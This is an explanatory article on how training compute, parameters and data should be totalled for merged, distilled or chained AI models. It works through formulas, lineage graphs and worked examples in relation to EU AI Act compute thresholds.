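# Counting training compute, parameters and data when AI models are merged, distilled or chained

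## What are the three totals, and what would make them additive?

People who build or regulate AI models describe a model's size with three totals: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute matters most in law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which regulators presume that a model needs extra oversight.

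The totals for training compute, parameters and data have a plain meaning when one company trains one model from scratch on text that people wrote. But a developer can also average the parameters of several existing models, train a new model on text that an older one generated, or carry out a series of these steps. Whether it makes sense to add up the totals of the source models then depends on what the sum is for.

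### The basic terms

A neural network, the type of program behind nearly all current AI models, contains many numbers in a fixed arrangement. These numbers are its parameters, or weights, and training gradually adjusts them in response to data. Some networks use only part of their weights on any one piece of input, so their total parameters (all those the model stores) outnumber their active parameters (those it uses for one token). In a dense network, the two counts are the same.

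A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and is the usual unit of training data for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 16.2 billion words of web text, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Compute estimates use the number of tokens processed, including repeats. One model in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) had a training set of 61 billion tokens, but its developer ran through the set 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens. Anyone adding up data has to decide whether to count the tokens in the training set or the tokens processed.

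A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would take about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

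Pre-training is the long training run on a large amount of general data that gives a model its general abilities. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are (lower is better).

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model, usually much shorter, to fit it for some task or style of answer. It is one of several methods known as post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Post-training can now take a larger share. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

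Merging means making one model from the weights of several others, called parent models, by averaging the weights or by joining the models' layers or modules. Averaging takes very little compute. For two models of 3.8 billion parameters, it takes one addition and one halving per parameter, or under 8 billion operations. Practically all the compute used to produce an averaged model went into making its parents.

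Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is also a parent, although none of its weights end up in the student. When the outputs are texts that the student's developer uses as training data, they are one form of synthetic data. Distillation needs new compute for the teacher to generate its outputs and for the student to learn from them. The teacher's training came earlier and may have served many other purposes.

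### Where the operations come from

For a dense transformer, the standard architecture for language models, a simple formula gives the training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter is multiplied by one number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass computes how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and takes about twice as much work, or about four operations.

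An appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, shows why it is twice. Suppose one layer turns an input x into an output y = xWᵀ, where the matrix W holds n weights, and L is the loss.

- Computing y costs 2n operations.
- Computing how the loss depends on the input, ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W, costs another 2n. The layer below needs this result for its own backward pass.
- Computing how the loss depends on the weights, ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx, costs 2n again. This is the result that the update of the weights uses.

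So the layer costs 6n operations per token, and the same holds for all the large matrix multiplications in the network.

The Commission's guidelines work an example with a model of 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ threshold.

The formula 6PD omits the work a transformer does to compare each token with the other tokens in its context (the stretch of text it processes at one time). This work grows with the length of the context and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues include it in their full expression for the forward pass, where its ratio to the main term is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). They could drop it because their contexts were 1,024 tokens long. With a width of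 4,096 and a context of 49,152 tokens, the extra work would equal the main term, and 6PD would give half the true count. The European Commission cites their paper for the formula but, apparently by mistake, uses the number of parameters in place of the width, requiring it to be well above one twelfth of the context length. Almost any language model meets that condition, including ones for which the formula is badly wrong.

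P can also be defined in more than one way. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Chinchilla, the other well-known scaling study, counted all parameters. For a network that is not dense, active parameters are the better guide to operations per token. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute has no equivalent of the generally accepted accounting principles used for money. So two careful people can get somewhat different totals for the same ordinary training run, even without merging or distillation.

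An ordinary training step takes 6 operations per parameter per token. Generating text, including a teacher model's synthetic data, takes about 2 because it uses only forward passes. Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, involves both generation and training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates its compute as the sum of a forward pass to generate the answers, a forward pass by a reference model to evaluate them, and an ordinary training step on them. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter for each token of the answers.

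### Why legislators count compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on six grounds. The first is that more compute tends to mean more capability and therefore more risk. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer cannot easily reduce it without getting a worse model. It is known before deployment and can be estimated before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Finally, it rises with cost, so thresholds spare small firms. (On their rather optimistic assumption about chip rental, 10²⁵ operations cost $7 million and 10²⁶ cost $70 million.) Their case depends mostly on the first ground, which combines three correlations, none of them perfect. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. The link between compute and loss is the best established. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when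 compute was well divided between model size and data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11%.

Parameter count and data size are weaker proxies for capability on their own. A developer can prune parameters without necessarily making the model less capable, and a token count doesn't measure the quality of the text. The Commission stresses that compute has the practical advantage of combining both in a single number, but still calls it "an imperfect proxy". Heim and Koessler call it a very crude one, fit only to pick out models for a closer look. Erben and colleagues say the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has since weakened, partly because of synthetic data and longer post-training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, still accepts thresholds as a pre-screen but thinks they no longer suffice,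 since developers now also gain capability by applying compute when a model is in use.

### What it means to add

A total is additive if the total for a combination equals the sum of the totals of its parts. The parts have to be separate for this to work. If they overlap, the overlap counts once:

total(A and B together) = total(A) + total(B) − total(what A and B share)

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 units of compute, then fine-tunes two copies of it for different purposes with 1 unit each. Each copy has a total of 101. Someone who merges the copies and adds their totals gets 202, but the chips performed only 102 units of work. The sum counts the 100 units twice because the pre-trained model is a shared ancestor of both copies. A reader can't detect this overlap from the two published totals without the merged model's lineage, which is the record of all the models, datasets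 and training runs behind it.

Even when nothing overlaps, adding up parameters and tokens before calculating compute gives the wrong total. The compute formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so it applies to one training run at a time, and only its results can be added. For example, two unrelated models with 1 billion parameters each, trained on 1 trillion tokens each, took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP apiece and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP together. Putting the combined 2 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens into the formula gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, twice the correct total.

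The word "total" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of operations carried out (expended compute), the number attributed to a particular model (credited compute), or the amount of compute that the model's performance corresponds to (effective compute).

Expended compute is additive as long as no operation is counted twice, because each operation on a chip is a separate event. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), for example, computes the FLOP of each training step from the tokens in that step and reports the running sum. The Commission's guidelines also allow a developer to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer does this for each period and adds the results. The same arithmetic applies whether the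 periods belong to one run or to the training of several parent models. The counts can be added once the list of operations is settled, but it can be hard to decide which operations to include. Some programs, for instance, compute intermediate results a second time to save memory, and one can count that work or leave it out.

Credited compute depends on the counting rule. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. A year later, a study by Erben and colleagues, with Heim as a co-author, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) goes further and counts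 all compute the developer uses upstream of the final system, including the training of a teacher, but exempts freely available resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. The choice of rule can decide a model's legal position. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and another tenth of that in fine-tuning stays under 10²⁵ FLOP by Heim and Koessler's rule but exceeds it by the rule in Erben and colleagues' study.

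Credited totals also don't have to add up across models. If a hundred developers each fine-tune the same pre-trained model, a rule may credit its full pre-training compute to each resulting model. The credits then sum to about a hundred times the compute actually performed. Crediting each model with a hundredth of the pre-training compute would fix the sum, but it would defeat the purpose of a threshold, because every model has the abilities that the whole of the pre-training produced. Double counting is an error when measuring the total work done, but it may be right when assessing the compute that contributed to a single model, though this has to be argued case by case.

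A model's effective compute is the compute that a reference training method would need to match its performance. The idea arose because training methods improve, so the same number of operations yields a better model than it did some years ago. Effective compute is always relative to a measure of performance. Heim and Koessler's example is a model with four times the effective compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, as judged by test loss. Effective compute has no general reason to be additive, and fine-tuning is a clear case where it is not. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning typically uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The total expended compute is then about 1.01 times that of the original model, while the effective compute may be 5 to 20 times as large.

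Adding the parents' effective compute could also overstate the merged model's, if the two parents have learned much the same things. For two parents trained with equal compute, additivity would mean that the merged model performs as well as a single model trained by the reference method with twice the compute of either. Only an experiment can settle whether it does, and the difference may be small, since doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4% on Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. Heim and Koessler add that there is no agreement on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it, and they advise regulators against using effective compute for now. A merged model might well match the single model on a mathematics benchmark but have a higher loss on general text.

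## How much training compute lies behind a merged model?

Averaging weights takes so little compute that almost all of a merged model's total comes from training its parents. How to add up that training compute depends on whether the parents share an ancestor. They usually do, because most merging methods start from fine-tuned copies of a single pre-trained model.

### How developers merge weights

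A developer who fine-tunes a model normally tries several settings, keeps the copy that scores best on held-out data and throws the others away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the copies instead. If θ₁ to θₖ are the lists of weights of k fine-tuned copies, then

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

Each weight in the soup is the mean of the weights at the same position in the k copies, so the soup is as large as one copy and takes no more compute to run. A uniform soup includes every copy. To make a greedy soup, the developer ranks the copies by held-out accuracy, starts with the best and adds the others one at a time, keeping each only if the soup's accuracy doesn't fall. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a recent uniform soup. The developers trained three copies of the same base checkpoint on a mixture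 of about 6 billion tokens, with different learning rates and data orders, and released the average of the three.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with the changes that fine-tuning makes. They subtract the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones and call the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

θ_new = θ_pre-trained + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)

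The developer chooses the scaling number λ by testing on held-out data. With λ = 1/k, the formula gives the plain average again. Developers can also subtract task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

If one copy raises a weight and another lowers it, averaging cancels part of both changes. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) deals with this in three steps. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and resets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then finds the direction, up or down, with the larger total change. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction. If three copies change a weight by +3, +2 and −1, plain averaging gives about +1.3,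 while TIES gives +2.5.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called DARE. Before merging, DARE sets a share p of the fine-tuning changes, picked at random, to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change in each weight the same. With p = 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its size. The researchers could often drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance, and they merged the models on CPUs alone. The method depends on the changes being small. Fine-tuning usually moved a weight by less than 0.002, but continued pre-training soon produced changes of around 0.03, and DARE then stopped working.

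Developers also average checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a single training run. *WSM* (2025), a paper on using such averages in pre-training, distinguishes this from merging independently trained models. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a team at ByteDance tested the technique on models with up to 200 billion total parameters and noted that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had reported using merging. A counting rule for merged models therefore also affects some models that most people would regard as the product of one ordinary run.

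Even with ten copies, plain averaging takes only ten operations per parameter, less than training a dense model on two tokens. TIES and DARE take somewhat more, but the extra is far too little to matter.

Searching for the best merge takes more compute. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), describes evolutionary merging, in which a program tries many combinations and repeatedly varies the most successful ones. This can take thousands of evaluations on large datasets. Suppose a developer tests 5,000 merges of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions each, at 500 tokens per question. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.04% of the compute for pre-training the same model on 2 trillion tokens.

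### Counting each run once

The history of a merged model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow for each training run. Take a base model that cost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ten copies of it, each fine-tuned with another 10²³ FLOP and then averaged:

```
start --6×10²⁴--> base --10²³--> copy 1  --+
                   |                       |
                   +-----10²³--> copy 2  --+
                   |      ...              +--> merged model
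                   +-----10²³--> copy 10 --+
```

To find the compute behind the merged model, follow the arrows back from it, list every training run on the way, and add up the list with each run appearing once. In symbols, if A(M) is the set of training runs behind a model M, and c(r) is the compute of run r, then

C(M) = Σ c(r), over all r in A(M)

For a merge of parents M₁ to Mₖ, A(M) is the union of A(M₁) to A(Mₖ). A union contains each element once, however many parents share it. For the ten copies this gives

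6 × 10²⁴ + 10 × 10²³ = 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each copy has a total of 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so summing the parents' totals gives 6.1 × 10²⁵ instead. The extra 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from counting the base model's training nine more times, though it was performed only once. The error would matter under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the correct total is below the threshold and the sum is about six times the threshold. With a base of B and k fine-tunes of F each, the correct total is B + kF, while the sum is k(B + F), so the excess is (k − 1)B and grows with the number of copies.

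When checkpoints come from one run, their training overlaps almost completely, because the last checkpoint includes all the training behind the earlier ones. The correct figure is therefore the total for the last checkpoint. Adding up the totals for the six checkpoints in A.X K2 would give almost six times the compute of the run.

Every fine-tuning run behind a merged model counts in full, whatever the parent's share of the average. Weighting each parent's compute by its share would give 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the ten fine-tunes, which leaves out nine of the ten fine-tuning runs. For a model made by subtracting a task vector, weighting would reduce the total by the compute used to train on toxic comments. The compute behind the changes that DARE drops also counts, because the developer had to complete the whole fine-tuning run to get the 10% that remain.

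The number of merged models can also grow very quickly without any new training. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 public fine-tunes of each of four base models, and tested merges of between 2 and 12 of them. Twelve fine-tunes can be combined in 4,083 ways if each merge is a plain average of two or more. All of these merges require only the training of one base model and twelve fine-tuning runs. Adding up the totals for every released model would therefore greatly overstate how much compute a country or an industry has used. According to Crisostomi, roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard are merged.

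### Parents with no shared ancestor

If two parent models share no training history, the sum of their training compute is the correct total because it counts nothing twice. A merge of two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each has 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP behind it, which is over the European threshold although each parent is under it.

But averaging two such models rarely produces anything useful, even when they have the same architecture and have learned the same task. The reason is that the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with inputs x and y and two hidden neurons, where φ is the function that each neuron applies to its input:

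- In network A, neuron 1 computes φ(x) and neuron 2 computes φ(y). The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output is φ(x) − φ(y).
- In network B, neuron 1 computes φ(y) and neuron 2 computes φ(x). The output weights are −1 and 1, so the output is again φ(x) − φ(y).

The two networks compute the same function. But in the network made by averaging their weights, both neurons compute φ((x + y)/2) and both output weights are zero, so the output is always zero.

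The d neurons in a layer can be put in d! orders without changing what the network does. Ten neurons have over 3.6 million possible orders. Training from a random starting point settles on one of them more or less by chance. Fine-tuned copies of a single base model mostly keep the order they got from pre-training, which is a large part of why they can be averaged.

Researchers measure the problem with the loss barrier. They take two models with about the same loss, move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, and measure how far the loss rises above the two models' average. Crisostomi recounts experiments in which others trained two copies of a network from a common checkpoint, with the data in different orders. For standard image models, the barrier disappeared if the copies separated after a fairly short period of shared training. But Yadav and colleagues cite evidence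 that interpolating between networks trained entirely separately could cause a catastrophic drop in accuracy.

Developers can reorder one model's neurons to match another's before averaging the two. Crisostomi reports a method that does this for several models at once and improves accuracy by up to 20% over earlier approaches when merging five. The networks were fairly small and mostly for images, so this isn't strong evidence that anyone could average two unrelated frontier language models. Developers can also avoid matching neurons by joining layers or modules from different models instead of averaging them.

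So averaging tends to work in exactly the cases where summing the parents' totals is wrong. If someone releases a good language model that is a plain average of several others, the most likely explanation is a shared ancestor, and a regulator should look for one before adding up the parents' totals.

### Why merging is hard to separate from ordinary training

Large training runs already involve many copies of a model. In data-parallel training, each worker (a chip or group of chips) holds a copy and processes different data. For each batch, worker i calculates a gradient gᵢ, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, and the workers average their gradients before updating. With the simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), averaging the updated weights would give the same result:

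average of (θ − ηgᵢ) = θ − η × (average of gᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Crisostomi therefore calls gradient averaging a rudimentary form of merging. Nobody disputes that the total should include every worker's compute and count their shared training history only once.

Workers can also average less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for training one model on groups of chips with slow connections between them. Each worker trains its own copy of the model for H steps. The workers then average their changes, use the average to update a shared copy, and start again from that copy, for T rounds in all. Apart from its sign, this average is an average of task vectors.

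Douillard and colleagues point out that if H is 1 and the workers use SGD, the method becomes ordinary data-parallel training with large batches. If T is 1 and the outer update is also plain SGD, it becomes a model soup. DiLoCo uses more elaborate optimisers, so changing H or T alone doesn't turn it exactly into either one. But a developer can choose almost any frequency of averaging between these extremes, and the results change gradually. When Douillard and colleagues raised H from 50 to 1,000 steps, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) increased by only 2.9%.

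Their main experiment also shows how much summing the parents' totals can overcount. They pre-trained a model of 150 million parameters for 24,000 steps, then gave copies to eight workers, which each trained for 64,000 steps and averaged every 500 steps. Counting each run once gives 24,000 + 8 × 64,000 = 536,000 worker-steps. Treating the eight copies as parents at each averaging and summing their totals would multiply the count by more than eight every round, producing a number with about 120 digits after 128 rounds.

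A rule can also undercount training compute. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then has eight workers continue training it with 10²⁴ FLOP each. If the workers average at every step, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they average only once, at the end, a rule that counts the base and a single branch gives 7 × 10²⁴, which is under the European threshold. Both cases use the same number of operations and could use the same data. Anyone who defends such a rule has to explain why the frequency of averaging should decide whether the model needs extra oversight.

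Ordinary training methods differ in how much they get out of the same compute. In a comparison by Douillard and colleagues, eight times the baseline compute gave a perplexity of 15.30 with larger batches, 15.02 with DiLoCo and 14.72 with eight times as many updates. No one suggests leaving out part of the compute when a developer uses larger batches, so all of it should also count when models are averaged once at the end of training, even though Douillard and colleagues call that method suboptimal.

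A better reason is control over the training. In a DiLoCo run, someone plans the whole project and arranges all the compute, while a hobbyist who averages ten public models did none of the training and may be unable to find out how much compute it used. This could justify crediting the hobbyist with less, but the rule would then depend on who arranged the training, and a company that trains ten branches itself and averages them once would still be credited with all of their compute. Asking whether there was "one model" or several during training doesn't separate the cases either, because *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which studies DiLoCo at larger scales, describes the replicas as separate models trained in parallel alongside a global one.

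Casper and colleagues use control to decide which compute to count. They treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot stay under a threshold by dividing the work. They acknowledge that crowdsourced and federated training, where many parties contribute to one model, will need more detailed standards. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train any weights that a developer combines, with no exception for infrequent averaging.

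### Discarded candidates and failed merges

The lineage graph includes only runs that fed into the final weights. One can object that rejected candidates contributed too, because the developer needed them in order to choose.

The objection has little practical effect for failed merges. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying several averages of late checkpoints and keeping the unmerged checkpoint from iteration 1,056,000. The averaging took almost no compute. The run had continued to at least iteration 1,064,000 to produce the later checkpoints, which is less than 1% more training.

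The compute spent on discarded training runs can be much larger. In one experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a model that links images and text. They note that choosing the best copy, averaging all 72 and making a greedy soup require the same training. The lineage rule nevertheless counts one fine-tuning run for the best copy, 72 for the average and a number in between for the greedy soup. With the figures from the earlier example (a base of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tunes of 10²³ each), the developer spends 1.32 × 10²⁵ FLOP in every case. The lineage total is 6.1 × 10²⁴ for the best copy and 7 × 10²⁴ for a greedy soup that keeps ten.

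Casper and colleagues would count the discarded branches. They argue that leaving them out lets developers hide substantial parts of a project, and a sweep of 72 runs shows how large those parts can be. The rejected runs also seem relevant to the result, since picking the best of 72 usually gives a better model than training one. But a rejected run adds nothing to the final weights. Developers of unmerged models also try out settings and abandon runs, so counting rejected candidates only for merged models would penalise merging for no good reason. The Commission's guidelines could be read either way. They count synthetic data that a developer generates and then filters out, but not exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it. An automatic sweep that feeds a greedy soup looks more like the filtered data than the exploratory research.

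A developer could report both the lineage total, which is the compute that went into the merged model's weights, and the project total, which is all the compute the developer used to get them. In one experiment, a ByteDance team trained a model on 1.4 trillion tokens, then continued training it in two branches of 250 billion tokens each. The team merged checkpoints from one branch and used the other for comparison. Training the merged model took 1.65 trillion tokens, while the whole experiment used 1.9 trillion, about 15% more.

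Even a project total should leave out rejected models that other people trained. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for task vectors that might improve their own fine-tuned models, and found 427 candidates. The compute they used to test these candidates belongs in the project total. The compute used to train the rejected ones does not, because other people trained those models for their own purposes and would have done so whether or not anyone later tried to merge them.

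## How much of the teacher's compute belongs to a distilled model?

The case for counting the parents' training compute is obvious for a merged model, which is made from their weights. It is less obvious for a distilled model, which learned from its teacher's outputs much as it might learn from text written by people, whose effort no rule counts. But the outputs would be of little use without the teacher's training, which often used far more compute than the student's.

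Many ordinary products raise this question. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that large AI companies routinely distil their own best models, and that Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A student model can learn from another model's answers, its reasoning or its judgments of which answers are better, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. Developers use three main methods of distillation, and each uses a different amount of the teacher's compute.

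One way is to match the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a training text contains the words "the soup was too hot". In ordinary training, the target after "too" is simply "hot". A teacher might give 50% to "hot", 30% to "salty" and smaller amounts to other words, and the student learns to reproduce the whole list. In the simplest setting, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use this loss for each token:

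loss = −Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a), over all tokens a in the vocabulary

If p_teacher is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others, this is the ordinary training loss. The text can come from any source, including people, but the teacher has to process every token of it.

Developers can also have the teacher write text and train the student on it like any other text. Most people now mean this by distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. Outside developers largely have to use this method, because commercial services don't reveal the information needed to match the teacher's probabilities.

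The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from the grades by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude models in this way.

On-policy distillation is a mixed method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes leading models that use this method, and others that use self-distillation, where a model learns from a version of itself. If that version is an earlier checkpoint of the student, the student's total already includes its training, which shouldn't be counted again.

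### The three costs

Busbridge and colleagues split the compute for distillation into the student's training, the teacher's forward passes and the teacher's training. With the usual factors of 6 for training and 2 for a forward pass, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P_S × D_S + 2 × P_T × D_F + 6 × P_T × D_T

P_S and P_T are the (active) parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they trained on, and D_F is the number of tokens the teacher scored, wrote or graded for the student.

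Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher could score all 10 trillion tokens so that the student can match its probabilities, or it could write 1 trillion of them, with the other 9 trillion coming from other sources.

| Cost in FLOP | Teacher scores every token | Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens |
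|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's forward passes | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Both of these | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's training | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| All three | 2.98 × 10²⁵ | 2.26 × 10²⁵ |

Scoring every token with the teacher takes more than four times as much compute as training the student. For each token, scoring takes 2 operations per teacher parameter and training takes 6 per student parameter, so scoring takes more compute whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Together, scoring and training come to just under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a modest amount of post-training could take the student over it.

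Grading usually involves fewer tokens. If the student writes 100 billion tokens of attempts and the teacher reads each token once, the teacher's share is 8 × 10²² FLOP, plus the compute needed to write the grades.

The teacher can run forward passes on many more tokens than end up in the training set, because developers often have it write several answers and keep only the good ones. If the teacher in the example wrote ten tokens for each one kept, producing the 1 trillion tokens would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as scoring the whole training set.

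Several students can also share the teacher's forward passes. Busbridge and colleagues consider a developer who stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing every probability for 10 trillion tokens of text would take 2 million terabytes, so in practice a developer would have to keep only those of the most likely tokens. Generated text is much easier to store. If four students train on the same trillion tokens written by the teacher, a count of the work done should include the 8 × 10²³ FLOP used to generate them only once. Teacher and student can also train side by side on the same text, and the forward pass the teacher needs for its own training can then supply the student's targets. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, notes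 that Meta used a form of this, called codistillation, for Llama 4 Maverick.

Apart from such sharing, there is a strong case for crediting the forward passes to the student, because they are done for its sake and replace work that its developer would otherwise have to do another way. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". He says that his team used millions of GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour) to make synthetic data for the open model Olmo 3, and that it didn't own the equivalent in chips. The amounts can be large relative to the student's training. Epoch AI puts the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, much of it written by OpenAI's larger GPT-4o, at about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute. But Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its widely used compute estimates, and by that method the student in the example has 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way.

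### Four ways to credit the teacher's training

The teacher's training is the largest item of compute in the example and the hardest to assign. A counting rule could assign the student all of it, none of it, an equal share with the teacher's other students, or only the part the developer did for this student. The next table shows the result under each rule if the teacher has four students and 10²⁴ FLOP of its training went into preparing it to teach this one.

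| Rule for the teacher's training | Credited to one student | Student's total if the teacher writes 1 trillion tokens | Student's total if the teacher scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.26 × 10²⁵ | 2.98 × 10²⁵ |
| Not at all | 0 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Divided among four students | 5 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.48 × 10²⁵ |
| Only the part for its sake | 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |

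Crediting a student with all of the teacher's compute treats it like a fine-tuned copy of a base model, because all of the teacher's training went into the model it learns from. As with fine-tuned copies, adding up the models' totals then counts the shared training several times. If the teacher writes a separate trillion tokens for each of the four students, the compute actually used is 2 × 10²⁵ + 4 × 2.6 × 10²⁴ = 3.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The four credited totals sum to 9.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because they include the teacher's training four times. If the teacher is also listed as a model, the sum rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

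A more serious objection is that full crediting ignores how much the student took from the teacher. A student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers would be credited with the same 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as one trained on a trillion tokens of the teacher's output. Text from language models is now common on the web, so without a minimum amount of teacher output, almost any new model would count as a student of several large ones. Teacher compute is also an indirect measure of what the student receives. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore produce equally good students, even if one used twice as much compute because its training was badly planned.

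Counting none of the teacher's compute toward the student is simple, and the sum across models stays right as long as the teacher is listed with its own total. According to Epoch AI, policies usually do this. The European Commission's guidelines contain an exemption for parent models, while Casper and colleagues would count a teacher unless it was already freely available. The weakness of this rule is that a company could train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it in-house and release only a student with a total of 2.6 × 10²⁴. Lambert says that leading laboratories do keep some models internal to generate synthetic data. A threshold would apply to such a teacher only if the law covers unreleased models.

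Dividing the teacher's training among its students also gives the right sum (if the teacher is a product itself, it needs a share too). But then a student's total depends on how many others exist:

student's total = 2.6 × 10²⁴ + (2 × 10²⁵)/k, for k students

With one student the total is 2.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with two it is 1.26 × 10²⁵ each. Adding a third lowers the total to about 9.3 × 10²⁴ each, which is below the European threshold, even though the first two models haven't changed. A developer could deliberately get under the threshold by distilling a tiny model that nobody needs. A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's text, would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04% of the teacher's training compute.

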